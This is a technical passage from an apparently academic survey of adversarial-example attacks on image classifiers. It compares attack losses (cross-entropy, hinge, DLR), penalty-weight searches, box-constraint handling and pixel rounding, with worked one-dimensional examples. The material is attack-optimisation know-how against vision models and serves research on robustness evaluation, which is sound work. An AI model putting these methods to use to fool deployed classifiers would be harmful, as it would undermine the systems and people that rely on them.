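Cross-entropy towards t, divided by log 2, is therefore an upper bound on the failure indicator. The attacker minimises this bound, just as a learner in ordinary training minimises an upper bound on classification error. The attack is certain to succeed if the input brings −log pₜ below log 2.

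The bound is not exact when there are more than two classes. Suppose the attacker can reach two inputs. At the first, t has a probability of 0.45 and a single rival has 0.55. At the second, t has 0.30 and nine rivals have about 0.08 each. Only the second is a success, but its cross-entropy is 1.20, compared with 0.80 for the first, so minimising cross-entropy would select the failure. Minimising the target deficit would select the success, because the deficit is 0.20 at the first input and −1.35 at the second.

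Fixing the target also avoids the problem in Gowal and colleagues' example, where maximising a convex function can end at the wrong edge of the set. For a linear classifier, the target deficit is convex because it is the maximum of several linear functions, and a convex function has no false local minima over a convex set. Cross-entropy towards t is also convex for a linear classifier. For deep networks, either loss may have false local minima.

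### Results about training and ranking classifiers

Researchers have also studied whether surrogate losses are suitable for training robust classifiers, and some of their negative results appear to count against surrogates in general. A surrogate is consistent if driving its average value to the minimum also drives the average error to the minimum. Calibration is the corresponding property at a single input. The hinge and logistic losses are consistent in ordinary two-class training. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) proves that no convex surrogate is consistent or calibrated when an attacker can move every input within a small ball.

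The difficulty arises where both labels are equally likely. A binary classifier predicts one label when its score is positive and the other when it is negative. If the loss φ is convex, the expected loss at score α, ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α), is smallest at α = 0. Training can therefore produce scores that are close to zero and change sign within the ball. The attacker can then cause an error whichever label is true, whereas a classifier that always predicted the same label would be wrong only half the time.

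In a corrigendum to their 2020 paper *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama reach the same negative conclusion about calibration for linear models. They also show that convex losses can be calibrated if the labels satisfy a low-noise condition. According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), consistency failures are rather atypical, because for data with a probability density they do not occur as long as the best robust classifier is essentially unique.

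A good surrogate can still exist for the attacker, who works with a fixed classifier and one input at a time. The target deficit has the correct sign at every input, regardless of the data distribution.

However, the value of a surrogate is a poor basis for comparing classifiers. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) found that only the 0/1 error always ranks classifiers in the same order as their worst-case error under a perturbation budget. The loss can differ from the 0/1 error only by a positive factor and a constant for each label. It must therefore take the same value on every correct prediction with a given label, but cross-entropy and the margin both vary with how far the correct class leads. A classifier with a worst-case error near 100% can even have a lower worst-case surrogate loss than one with no errors. Le and colleagues also found pairs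 of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy and classification error ranked in opposite orders. An evaluator can therefore use a surrogate to find adversarial examples, but should compare models by counting successes or measuring distances.

### The scale of the logits

Multiplying all logits by a positive constant changes the surrogate losses but not the predicted labels, so the set of adversarial examples stays the same. In the one-dimensional example, multiplying the logits by 10 turns the deficit into 25 − 50δ, and the smallest c for which the hinge solution reaches the boundary drops from 0.2 to 0.02. A c that works for one model may therefore be useless for another, though an attack that searches for c on each image can compensate.

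For untargeted cross-entropy, scaling can remove the gradient altogether. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as

∇(−log pᵧ) = (pᵧ − 1)∇Zᵧ + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ∇Zᵢ.

When pᵧ is close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0. If a single rival trails class y by 20 logits, it gets about two billionths of the probability, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds pᵧ to exactly 1. Croce and Hein found a defended CIFAR-10 model in which nearly all entries of the gradient were zero, so projected gradient descent achieved almost nothing. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack far more effective without changing the classifier's decisions.

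The gradient of targeted cross-entropy also fades, but as pₜ approaches 1, well after the attack has succeeded. Minimum-norm attacks don't need to raise pₜ that high, but attacks meant to fool other models as well often do. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) lists several proposed replacements for cross-entropy in such attacks, including the plain logit of the target class and logits scaled down by a temperature.

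The logit margin avoids the exponentials but is still proportional to α. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference of logits. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as Z₍₁₎, Z₍₂₎ and so on, their Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −(Zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎).

A constant added to all logits cancels in both differences, and a factor α multiplying them cancels in the ratio. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is correct and positive when it is wrong. Rony and colleagues reverse the sign of this ratio and use it as the constraint in their minimum-norm attack.

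The targeted version is

−(Zᵧ − Zₜ) / (Z₍₁₎ − ½(Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)).

The new denominator prevents a case where the gradient vanishes. If the correct class ranked first and the target third, the old denominator would equal Zᵧ − Zₜ, and the ratio would be constant at −1.

This loss does not meet Carlini and Wagner's requirement, even after a change of sign. It is positive whenever the logit of t exceeds that of the correct class, even if a third class has a higher logit than both. That is enough for Croce and Hein, who run the attack against several targets in turn and accept any misclassification. An attacker who needs class t can put the target deficit in the numerator. With sorted logits of 10, 6, 4 and 2 and the target in second place, the deficit is 4, the denominator is 7 and the ratio is 0.57. Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change the ratio.

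Croce and Hein compared the losses in untargeted attacks on 43 models defended against L-infinity perturbations. With APGD, the models' average accuracy under attack was 54.0% for cross-entropy, 49.5% for the margin loss and 48.5% for DLR (lower means a stronger attack). On individual models, the margin loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better, so the ratio in DLR mainly protects against occasional severe failures. For L2 perturbations, the losses performed about equally well.

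Normalising the logits before applying cross-entropy also removes their scale. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide the logits by the gap between the two highest, treat that gap as a constant during differentiation, and multiply the result by a factor chosen to minimise rounding error. They argue that the margin and DLR losses may weaken an attack by ignoring most of the logits, and report stronger attacks than with either loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

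Attackers can also change the loss during a run. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) uses cross-entropy to initialise the attack and DLR for the main optimisation. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack was 70.3% with cross-entropy alone, 68.2% with DLR alone and 67.7% with the combination. The reverse order gave 69.6%. Targeted APGD reached 67.3% but took about seven times as long.

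## Weighting distance against success

A penalty objective uses a constant to weight the distance term against the loss term. The distance term is lowest at the original image, and the loss term is lowest somewhere inside the target class. If the loss has too little weight, the attack stops short of the target class. With too much weight, the perturbation may be larger than necessary. How precisely the attacker has to choose the constant depends on the loss, and for some losses no value gives the closest adversarial example.

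### Two places for the constant

Szegedy and colleagues put the constant on the distance. They call it c, but the letter b keeps it apart from the weight on the loss. Their attack minimises

b · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The optimiser, L-BFGS, estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients. The attack minimises the objective for one value of b, checks the predicted label, and then repeats with another value.

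Carlini and Wagner put the constant on the loss and minimise

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

under the same box constraint, with the distance squared in their L2 attack. Dividing the first objective by b does not move its minimum, so for the same distance and loss, b corresponds to c = 1/b. The two conventions describe the same family of problems, but a large b favours a small perturbation and a large c favours success.

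Szegedy and colleagues look for the "minimum c > 0" at which the minimiser gets the target label, but they put the constant on the distance, where there is normally no such minimum. The closer this constant, b, is to zero, the less the distance matters and the more easily the attack succeeds, so the search would run towards zero and ignore the size of the perturbation. Choosing the smallest successful value makes sense only with the constant on the loss, where it gives the distance the most influence. With the constant on the distance, they needed the largest successful b. The mistake is probably only in the write-up, since the perturbations they found were very small.

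A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), repeats both the formula and the search for a minimum. Tabacof and Valle's *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) had already given a consistent version, which multiplies the cross-entropy by the constant and searches for "the lowest, but still feasible, value". Carlini and Wagner multiply the distance by the constant when they describe the L-BFGS attack, but they search for the value that yields the closest adversarial example, which is correct whichever term the constant multiplies.

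### The one-dimensional example with three losses

In the one-dimensional example, the squared distance is δ², the target deficit is 2.5 − 5δ, and the closest success is at δ = 0.5. With the hinge, the objective is

δ² + c · max(2.5 − 5δ, 0).

While the attack fails, the objective's slope is 2δ − 5c, which is zero at δ = 2.5c. If c is below 0.2, the minimum is at this point, which is less than 0.5, so the attack fails. If c is 0.2 or more, the objective falls until δ = 0.5 and rises afterwards, so the minimum is at the closest success.

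With two classes, the cross-entropy towards t is log(1 + exp(2.5 − 5δ)), and the slope of the objective is

2δ − 5c / (1 + exp(5δ − 2.5)).

At δ = 0.5 this equals 1 − 2.5c, which is zero only when c = 0.4. If c is smaller, the attack fails, and if it is larger, the perturbation is larger than necessary.

Squaring the hinge gives a third loss, which is smooth at the boundary. Its minimum is at δ = 0.5 − 0.5/(1 + 25c), which is below 0.5 for every c.

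| c | Hinge | Squared hinge | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 (fails) | 0.36 (fails) | 0.20 (fails) |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.42 (fails) | 0.34 (fails) |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 (fails) | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 (fails) | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.496 (fails) | 0.80 (box limit) |

With cross-entropy, the attack reaches the box limit once c exceeds about 1.75. Without the box, it would reach about 0.99 at c = 5. With the hinge, the minimum is still in the right place at c = 5, even though this value is 25 times larger than necessary.

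Squaring the distance also affects where the minimum falls at small weights. If |δ| replaces δ², the slope of the hinge objective is 1 − 5c everywhere between 0 and 0.5, so the minimum stays at δ = 0 for every c below 0.2 and jumps to 0.5 above it.

### How large the weight has to be

Carlini and Wagner state that the penalised and constrained problems are equivalent, in the sense that some c > 0 gives both the same optimal solution. They make this claim without proof for all seven of their candidate losses, but it holds for only some of them.

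Take a loss f that is zero when the attack succeeds and positive when it fails, such as the hinge. Let D(x') be the distance term, squared or not, and let D* be its smallest value among valid successful inputs. At the closest success, the objective equals D*. No other success can do better, because its loss is also zero and its distance is at least D*. A failing input x' does no better as long as

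D(x') + c · f(x') ≥ D*.

Rearranging gives the condition

c ≥ (D* − D(x')) / f(x') for every valid failing x'.

Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, proves in general that the penalty is exact if and only if the ratio has a finite upper bound, and that the least such bound is the least exact weight. At that weight, a failing input may have the same penalised objective value as the closest successful input. For any larger weight, the penalised and constrained problems have exactly the same solutions.

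In the example, the ratio is

(0.25 − δ²) / (2.5 − 5δ) = (0.5 + δ) / 5.

It is 0.1 at the original input and approaches 0.2 at the boundary, which again gives the threshold of 0.2. For any classifier, the distance at the original input is zero, so c must be at least D*/f(x), the smallest successful distance divided by the initial loss.

The ratio is positive only for inputs closer to x than the closest success. Among these, f can approach zero only near a closest success, because the box is closed and bounded and f is continuous, so the ratio is bounded elsewhere. Near a closest success, the numerator and denominator both approach zero, and whether the ratio stays bounded depends on how fast each shrinks. If f is at least some fixed positive multiple of the distance from the region of class t, the bound is finite.

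Suppose the closest success δ* lies strictly inside the box, only one rival class ties with t there, and the deficit u has a nonzero gradient. For the squared L2 distance and the hinge, the ratio near that point then has the limiting upper value

2‖δ*‖ / ‖∇u‖.

This is 2 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.2 in the example. The weight must therefore be larger when the adversarial example is further away or when the logits change more slowly with the input.

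For ReLU networks, such as the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models that Carlini and Wagner trained, the bound is finite whenever some valid input gets the label t. The logits of such a network are piecewise linear with a finite number of pieces, and on any piece where the hinge reaches zero, the rate at which it does so cannot be arbitrarily small. The equivalence claim is therefore correct on these networks for f₆, the hinge on logits.

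It could fail with smooth activation functions. For example, if the deficit near the boundary were (0.5 − δ)³, the ratio would be (0.5 + δ)/(0.5 − δ)², which has no upper bound. Such a failure requires the gradient of the deficit to be zero exactly at the closest success, so it should be rare.

### Why a squared hinge needs an unlimited weight

Squaring the hinge causes the same problem deliberately. In the example the ratio becomes

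(0.25 − δ²) / (2.5 − 5δ)² = (0.5 + δ) / (25(0.5 − δ)),

which grows without limit as δ approaches 0.5. At the boundary the squared hinge has a slope of zero but the distance does not. A small step h back towards the original input saves an amount proportional to h and adds a penalty proportional to h². For a small enough h the saving is larger, whatever the value of c.

Dolgopolik gives the general version of this argument. A penalty that is never negative and is zero on the allowed set is at its minimum there, so if it is smooth, its derivative there is zero. The solution of the constrained problem can then minimise the penalised objective only if no small step away from that solution reduces the distance to first order, which is normally false unless the original input already has the label t. An exact penalty therefore generally needs a kink at the boundary, like the one in the hinge.

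As c grows, the squared-hinge solution approaches the boundary from the failing side. The attacker can succeed by aiming slightly past the boundary. A very large c makes the objective harder to minimise. In the example, the objective's second derivative is 2 + 50c before success and 2 afterwards, so with c = 100, gradient descent is stable on the failing side only for step sizes below about 0.0004. With many pixels, gradient descent with such small steps moves very slowly along the boundary, where the curvature may be far lower.

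### Losses for which no weight works

The condition on c assumes that f is zero throughout the target region. Cross-entropy and the softplus loss f₇ continue to fall after the attack succeeds, so a more distant successful example can have a lower objective than the closest one. This puts an upper limit on c as well as a lower one. In the example, both limits are 0.4, so only c = 0.4 works.

After a small change to the example, no weight c puts the minimum of the cross-entropy objective at the closest success. Suppose the deficit follows the same line until δ = 0.55 and then falls ten times as steeply. The closest success is still at δ = 0.5, and c = 0.4 is still the only weight for which the objective has zero slope there, so no other weight can have its minimum at that point. But with c = 0.4, the objective is 0.53 at δ = 0.5 and 0.38 at δ = 0.6, so its minimum is elsewhere too. The softplus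 loss f₇ differs from this cross-entropy only by a constant, so the equivalence claim is false for f₇ in general. The hinge objective still has its minimum at δ = 0.5 for any c of at least 0.2, because the change affects only inputs where the hinge is already zero.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a shorter counterexample, which they adapted from work by Degrave and Korshunova. The constrained problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies strictly between 0 and 1. Since cos x falls and sin x rises over this range, the solution is the largest allowed x, which is arcsin ε. The weighted sum is

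cos x + c · sin x.

This function is strictly concave on the interval, so its minimum is always at an end, and no weight places it at arcsin ε. The function equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 and the constraint fails. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint with slack but has the worst possible objective. If c = 1, both ends are minima.

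Ramirez and colleagues explain the failure with the curve of possible trade-offs between the objective and the constraint function. Optimizing a fixed weighted sum of the two can reach only points on the curve's convex envelope. Here the curve is a concave quarter circle, so only its two ends are reachable.

Their criticism covers sums that include the constraint function itself. They explicitly exclude classical penalty methods, which penalise only the violation of a constraint. The difference is easy to see in their own example. With ε = 0.5, replace sin x in the sum by max(sin x − 0.5, 0). The condition on c becomes

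c ≥ (cos(π/6) − cos x) / (sin x − 0.5) for every x above π/6.

The right-hand side is largest at x = π/2, where it equals √3, or about 1.73. Any c above √3 gives the correct solution, x = π/6. The hinge on the target deficit is a penalty of this kind. An attack that adds the raw deficit with no floor instead minimises the kind of weighted sum they criticise.

Convexity only partly removes the problem. Szegedy and colleagues say that their penalty method would give the exact solution if the loss were convex. Ramirez and colleagues prove a version of this for a weighted sum of convex terms, provided the weights equal the Lagrange multipliers of the constrained problem. Their result applies to cross-entropy with two classes and a linear classifier, because the loss is below log 2 exactly when the target class t has the higher score.

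With three or more classes, convexity does not guarantee that some value of c recovers the closest success. At that input, the perturbation usually points straight across the boundary between the target and one other class. The gradient of cross-entropy includes a contribution from every non-target class, weighted by its probability, so it usually points in a slightly different direction. When it does, no value of c can make the gradients of the two terms cancel there, even for a linear classifier.

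### What gradient descent finds

An exact penalty guarantees only that the penalized objective has the same global minimum as the constrained problem. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that penalty methods may return a solution that violates the original constraint. One reason is that the deficit can have a local minimum above zero, where the attack fails. Descent can stop near this minimum, and raising c then only moves the result closer to it.

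The hinge on probabilities, f₂, shows that an exact penalty can still perform poorly in practice. If u is the target deficit in logits, the difference in probabilities is pₜ(eᵘ − 1), which is at least pₜ · u whenever the attack fails. The probability pₜ has a positive minimum over the box, so f₂ is never less than a fixed fraction of f₆. A penalty at least as large as an exact one is also exact, so some finite weight works for f₂ wherever one works for f₆. Yet f₂ did far worse than f₆ in Carlini and Wagner's comparison, because softmax creates flat regions.

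The size of c also affects the path the optimiser takes. Carlini and Wagner ran the hinge attack on MNIST with logarithmically spaced values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but the adversarial examples were then further from the original images. For an exact penalty, the distance should stay constant once c is large enough, so most of this increase presumably comes from the optimiser. Carlini and Wagner argue that a large c makes the early steps too greedy, so that they follow whichever direction reduces the loss most easily.

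Even in one dimension, a large weight makes the run less precise. With the hinge, c = 10 and a step size of 0.02, the first step takes δ to the box limit of 0.8. The distance term then reduces δ by 4% per step until it reaches 0.511, and the next step takes it to 0.490, where the attack fails and the loss sends δ back to 0.8. This cycle repeats, so the run never finds a success closer than 0.511. With c = 0.25 and the same step size, the first success takes 40 steps but is closer, at 0.503. With thousands of pixels, overshooting can also take the run to a different part of the boundary, from which it may not reach the closest point.

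### Searching for the weight

The attacker does not know the least exact weight in advance, because computing it requires D*. Attacks therefore search for c by trial and error. A short argument shows why bisection is suitable. Let c' be larger than c, and let the two minimisers have distances D' and D and losses f' and f. Each is the best for its own weight, so

D + c · f ≤ D' + c · f' and D' + c' · f' ≤ D + c' · f.

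Adding these inequalities gives (c' − c)(f' − f) ≤ 0, so the larger weight gives a loss that is no higher. The first inequality then implies that its distance is no lower.

With the hinge, a loss of zero means success, so once the global minimiser succeeds at some c, it succeeds at every larger one. That minimiser is also the closest success, so in theory any successful c is as good as any other. The smallest is preferable in practice because, according to Carlini and Wagner, it makes gradient descent reduce both terms together instead of one before the other. With cross-entropy and two classes, the smallest successful c is also preferable mathematically, because increasing c further never shrinks the perturbation and may enlarge it.

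Cross-entropy with more than two classes can make bisection fail even if the optimiser is perfect, because a failed attack can have a lower cross-entropy than a successful one. In the earlier comparison, the failure had 0.80 and the success 1.20. Suppose the only choices are the original input, with a cross-entropy of 5, the success at distance 1 and the failure at distance 2. The success then has the lowest objective for c between about 0.26 and 2.5, and the failure has the lowest for every larger c. A search that starts at a low c and takes large steps could skip the whole successful range.

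Tabacof and Valle published a complete procedure for finding the weight before Carlini and Wagner did. It starts with a very small weight and doubles it until the attack succeeds. It then bisects the interval between zero and the successful weight, lowering the upper limit to the midpoint after a success and raising the lower limit to the midpoint after a failure, until the interval is shorter than a chosen tolerance. Each trial runs L-BFGS for up to 150 iterations, starting from an earlier solution to save time.

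In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of 10,000 Adam steps for each image and target, a total of 200,000 gradient steps. They chose 10,000 for completeness, but in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 steps.

The released code (Carlini, 2016, *l2_attack.py*) runs nine rounds by default. It starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by 10 after each failure until it finds a success, then bisects. Unlike Tabacof and Valle's search, it starts every round from the original image. A round counts as successful if any step in it produced the target label, and the code returns the successful image closest to the original from all rounds.

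Applied to the one-dimensional example, with exact minimisation in each round, this schedule gives:

| Round | c with the hinge | Result δ | c with cross-entropy | Result δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | fails | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | fails |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.325 | fails |
| 7 | 0.213 | 0.50 | 0.438 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.156 | fails | 0.381 | fails |
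| 9 | 0.184 | fails | 0.409 | 0.505 |

The hinge gives the right answer at the first success, and the remaining rounds do not improve it. Cross-entropy needs all nine rounds to come within 0.005 of that answer. On a real network, later rounds can also improve the hinge's result, because the optimiser takes a different path for each value of c.

Carlini and Wagner also tested the smallest successful c in practice. It gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98% of cases, where "best" means the shortest distance the same attack found with any c. These figures therefore don't account for closer examples that the attack missed at every c. The smallest successful c was often not quite the best one. Keeping the closest successful example from all rounds, as the code does, removes some of the excess distance without extra computation.

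A single weight for all images would work badly. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST with nine search steps and plotted the best weight for each image. The weights ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), a factor of about 65,000. Models trained on adversarial examples often needed larger weights. This fits the formula 2‖δ*‖/‖∇u‖, since such training is meant to push adversarial examples further away and may also make the logits change more slowly.

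The search makes penalty attacks slow. On ImageNet, Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours to run the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 images. Ramirez and colleagues describe the same problem in training, where each trial requires a full training run. In one of their experiments, bisection took seven runs to find a penalty that left about half of a small network's weights active. Several later attacks avoid the outer search by adjusting the weight, or the size of the perturbation, within a single run.

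## Keeping the input inside its valid range

Both penalty objectives in the last section keep the box constraint as a separate condition. An attacker could turn it into a third term, such as a weight b times the amount by which the input leaves the box, but would then have two weights to search for. If b is too small, the attack returns invalid images. Take again the case where valid inputs in the one-dimensional example stop at 0.6, or δ = 0.4, and none of them gets the label t. With the hinge and c = 1, the objective is

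δ² + max(2.5 − 5δ, 0) + b · max(δ − 0.4, 0).

For any b below 4, the minimum is at δ = 0.5. The attack then reports success at an invalid input, 0.7.

Clamping always keeps the input inside its valid range, so attackers have little reason to accept this risk. Rony and colleagues adapt the penalty on the class requirement throughout the run but clamp the pixels to [0, 1] after each step.

### Bounded solvers, projection and clipping

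The L-BFGS attack uses L-BFGS-B, a version of the optimiser that accepts a lower and an upper limit for every variable. It identifies which pixels should stay at a limit and applies its curvature estimate to the others. This enforces the limits well, but the attacker has to use that particular solver. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found adversarial examples of the same quality, and Adam was much faster than the other two. None of them supports limits natively, so the attacker has to enforce them some other way.

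Projection takes an ordinary step and then clamps each pixel. This works well with plain gradient descent, but an optimiser with momentum carries over part of its previous step, and clamping changes the pixel without changing this stored velocity. Suppose a pixel reaches 1 with a velocity of 0.1 per step, the optimiser keeps 90% of the velocity at each step, and the gradient contributes −0.02. The next velocities are 0.07, 0.043, 0.019 and −0.003, so the pixel stays at 1 for three steps before it decreases. Adam also averages past gradients and can lag in the same way.

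Clipping inside the objective leaves the stored value unrestricted and clamps it only when computing the objective. This keeps the optimiser's records consistent, but the clamp's output is constant outside the box. In the one-dimensional example with the hinge, c = 10 and a step size of 0.02, the first step takes δ to 1.0, which gives an input of 1.2. If both terms use the clamped input, the objective equals 0.64 for every δ above 0.8, so its gradient there is zero and δ never changes again.

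Carlini and Wagner warn of such flat spots, although their formula clamps only the input to the loss f. In that version the distance term still has a slope of 2δ, which brings the run back to a success at δ = 0.520. With the same settings, the projection run in the last section reached 0.511.

### The tanh substitution

The fourth treatment replaces each pixel with a new variable w that can take any real value:

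x' = (tanh w + 1) / 2.

Since tanh w lies between −1 and 1, x' always lies between 0 and 1, so the attacker can minimise over w without a constraint, using any optimiser. Zhao and colleagues use the same substitution for the copy of the image that the class requirement applies to, which lets them run Adam on it.

The derivative of tanh w is 1 − tanh² w, and tanh w = 2x' − 1, so

dx'/dw = ½(1 − (2x' − 1)²) = 2x'(1 − x').

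| x' | w | dx'/dw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.02 |

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to w is the gradient with respect to x' multiplied by this factor. Converting the change in w back into a change in x' multiplies by the factor again, so a small step of plain gradient descent moves the pixel in proportion to the factor's square. For the same gradient with respect to x', a pixel at 0.99 moves about 1/640 as far as one at 0.5. Adam divides each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient, which cancels one of the two factors and reduces the ratio to about 1/25.

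In the one-dimensional example, the original input and the closest success are both far from the limits, so the factor does little harm. With c = 10 and a step size of 0.02 again, the run reaches its first success in three steps, at δ = 0.55, and then drifts back to 0.502 before it crosses the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner describe the substitution as a smoothed form of clipping that avoids getting stuck. The gradient factor is never zero in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic tanh w rounds to 1 once w exceeds about 9, and the factor becomes exactly zero.

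An attack that starts at the original image has to compute w = artanh(2x − 1), which is infinite when a pixel value x is 0 or 1. This affects most pixels in an MNIST image, because the background is exactly 0. Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem by scaling with ½ + ε instead of ½, for a tiny ε. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) multiplies 2x − 1 by 0.999999 before taking the inverse and divides by the same constant on the way back. Either change makes the reachable range slightly wider than the box, by half a millionth at each end in the toolbox.

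The rescaling makes w finite but leaves the gradient tiny. With the toolbox's constant, a pixel at 1 starts at w = 7.25, where the gradient is multiplied by about 0.000001. Plain gradient descent hardly moves such a pixel. Adam can move it, but with a learning rate of 0.01 it needs about 500 steps to bring the pixel down to 0.99.

The substitution can also enforce a fixed L-infinity budget. Each pixel must then stay within the box and within ε of its original value, which leaves a single shorter interval. For their L-infinity attack, Nicolae and colleagues map that interval to the whole real line and minimise only the classification loss, because every value of w meets both limits.

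### How much the choice matters

The MNIST results given earlier for the seven losses all used the tanh substitution. Carlini and Wagner also ran the comparison with clipping and with projection. With the hinge on logits, every attack succeeded under all three treatments, at these mean L2 distances:

| | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh substitution | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
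| Clipping in the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Projection | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |

For random targets, clipping gave distances 18% longer than tanh did, while projection gave distances about 2% shorter. The strength of the Carlini-Wagner attack therefore does not come from the tanh substitution. Projection worked as well as tanh with Adam, even though it conflicts with Adam's momentum. MNIST is a demanding test for tanh because many pixels start where its gradient is smallest, yet tanh did only slightly worse than projection.

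The treatments differed more with the weaker losses. With the hinge on probabilities and the hardest target, the success rate was 18% with tanh, 40% with clipping and 53% with projection. But the successes under projection had a mean distance of 18.9, and the maximum possible distance between two MNIST images is 28, so most of them were not small perturbations.

### Projecting onto the box and a second set

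A fixed-budget attack must keep its input inside both the box and a ball around the original image. The simplest method projects onto the ball and then clamps to the box. Liang and colleagues prove that this gives the nearest allowed point for L-infinity. For L2, the resulting point is allowed but generally not the nearest.

The error can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose an image has two pixels, at 0.9 and 0.5, the L1 budget is 0.4, and a gradient step proposes changes of 0.5 and 0.3. Projecting onto the L1 ball reduces the changes to 0.3 and 0.1, and clamping then cuts the first to 0.1, because that pixel cannot exceed 1. The attack therefore uses only half its budget. The nearest point that satisfies both constraints has changes of 0.1 and 0.3, which use the full budget.

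Croce and Hein (2021) show in *Mind the Box* that this shortcut keeps L1 attacks from reaching part of the allowed set, and that the exact projection takes essentially no longer than projecting onto the L1 ball alone. On two CIFAR-10 models, the exact projection improved every attack tested in almost all cases.

The box also changes which step is steepest. Without it, the steepest step under an L1 budget changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, that pixel would change by 12, although its whole range is 1. With the box, the step has to spread over many pixels. For uniformly random images at this budget, Croce and Hein prove that it changes at least 18 pixels on average, and they find numerically that the average is above 24.

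Minimum-norm attacks can enforce the box constraint within a step towards the class boundary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces FAB, which approximates the difference between two logits by a linear function at the current input. The points where this function is zero form a hyperplane that approximates the class boundary. FAB then finds the nearest point that lies both on the hyperplane and in the box.

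If the target deficit for the same two pixels is 0.5 − 2δ₁ − δ₂, the nearest point on the hyperplane under L2, ignoring the box, has changes of 0.2 and 0.1. Clamping cuts the first change to 0.1, which leaves a deficit of 0.2, so the attack fails even though the linear formula is exact. DeepFool, an earlier attack, projects and clamps this way and needs further steps to make up the shortfall.

The exact solution changes each pixel by its coefficient times a common multiplier, holds any pixel that reaches its limit, and increases the multiplier until the point reaches the hyperplane. In this example, the first pixel stops at a change of 0.1, the multiplier rises to 0.3, and the second pixel changes by 0.3. With n pixels, sorting the multipliers at which pixels reach their limits gives the solution in O(n log n) time. If no point in the box reaches the hyperplane, FAB moves to the corner of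 the box closest to the hyperplane.

In each iteration, FAB projects both the current input and the original image in this way and takes a weighted average of the two results. The average also lies on the hyperplane and in the box, because both sets are convex. FAB then overshoots slightly to make sure it crosses the real boundary, so it still needs an ordinary clamp at the end.

FAB did much better than DeepFool in Croce and Hein's tests, but they did not test a variant that removes only the exact projection, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from that projection.

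### Rounding to 256 levels

An input in the box may still not be a valid image. Ordinary image files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, while the optimiser works with real numbers. Carlini and Wagner ignore this during optimisation and then round 255x' to the nearest integer.

Rounding moves a pixel by at most 1/510, but a minimum-norm attack ends next to the class boundary, so even this small change can make it fail. In the one-dimensional example, the closest successful input is x' = 0.7, which corresponds to level 178.5. Rounding down to 178 leaves a target deficit of 0.01, so the attack fails. Rounding up to 179 succeeds and raises the squared distance only from 0.250 to 0.252.

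Carlini and Wagner repair images that fail after rounding with a greedy search over whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time. They report that this search never failed, and their published success rates count only images that still work after rounding. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats rounding as an optimisation problem. In the simplest version, the method rounds each pixel up or down, looking for the combination that is hardest to detect while remaining adversarial.

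Without the repair, rounding can undo many of an attack's successes. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 published tools and checked their images again after rounding. Fourteen of the tools lost some of their successes. On 100 ImageNet images, the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack fell from 100% to 10%, and that of L-BFGS from 100% to 77%. An attack that changes pixels by whole levels lost no successes. The Carlini-Wagner result conflicts with the claim that the greedy search never fails, so the test presumably used the released code without that step.

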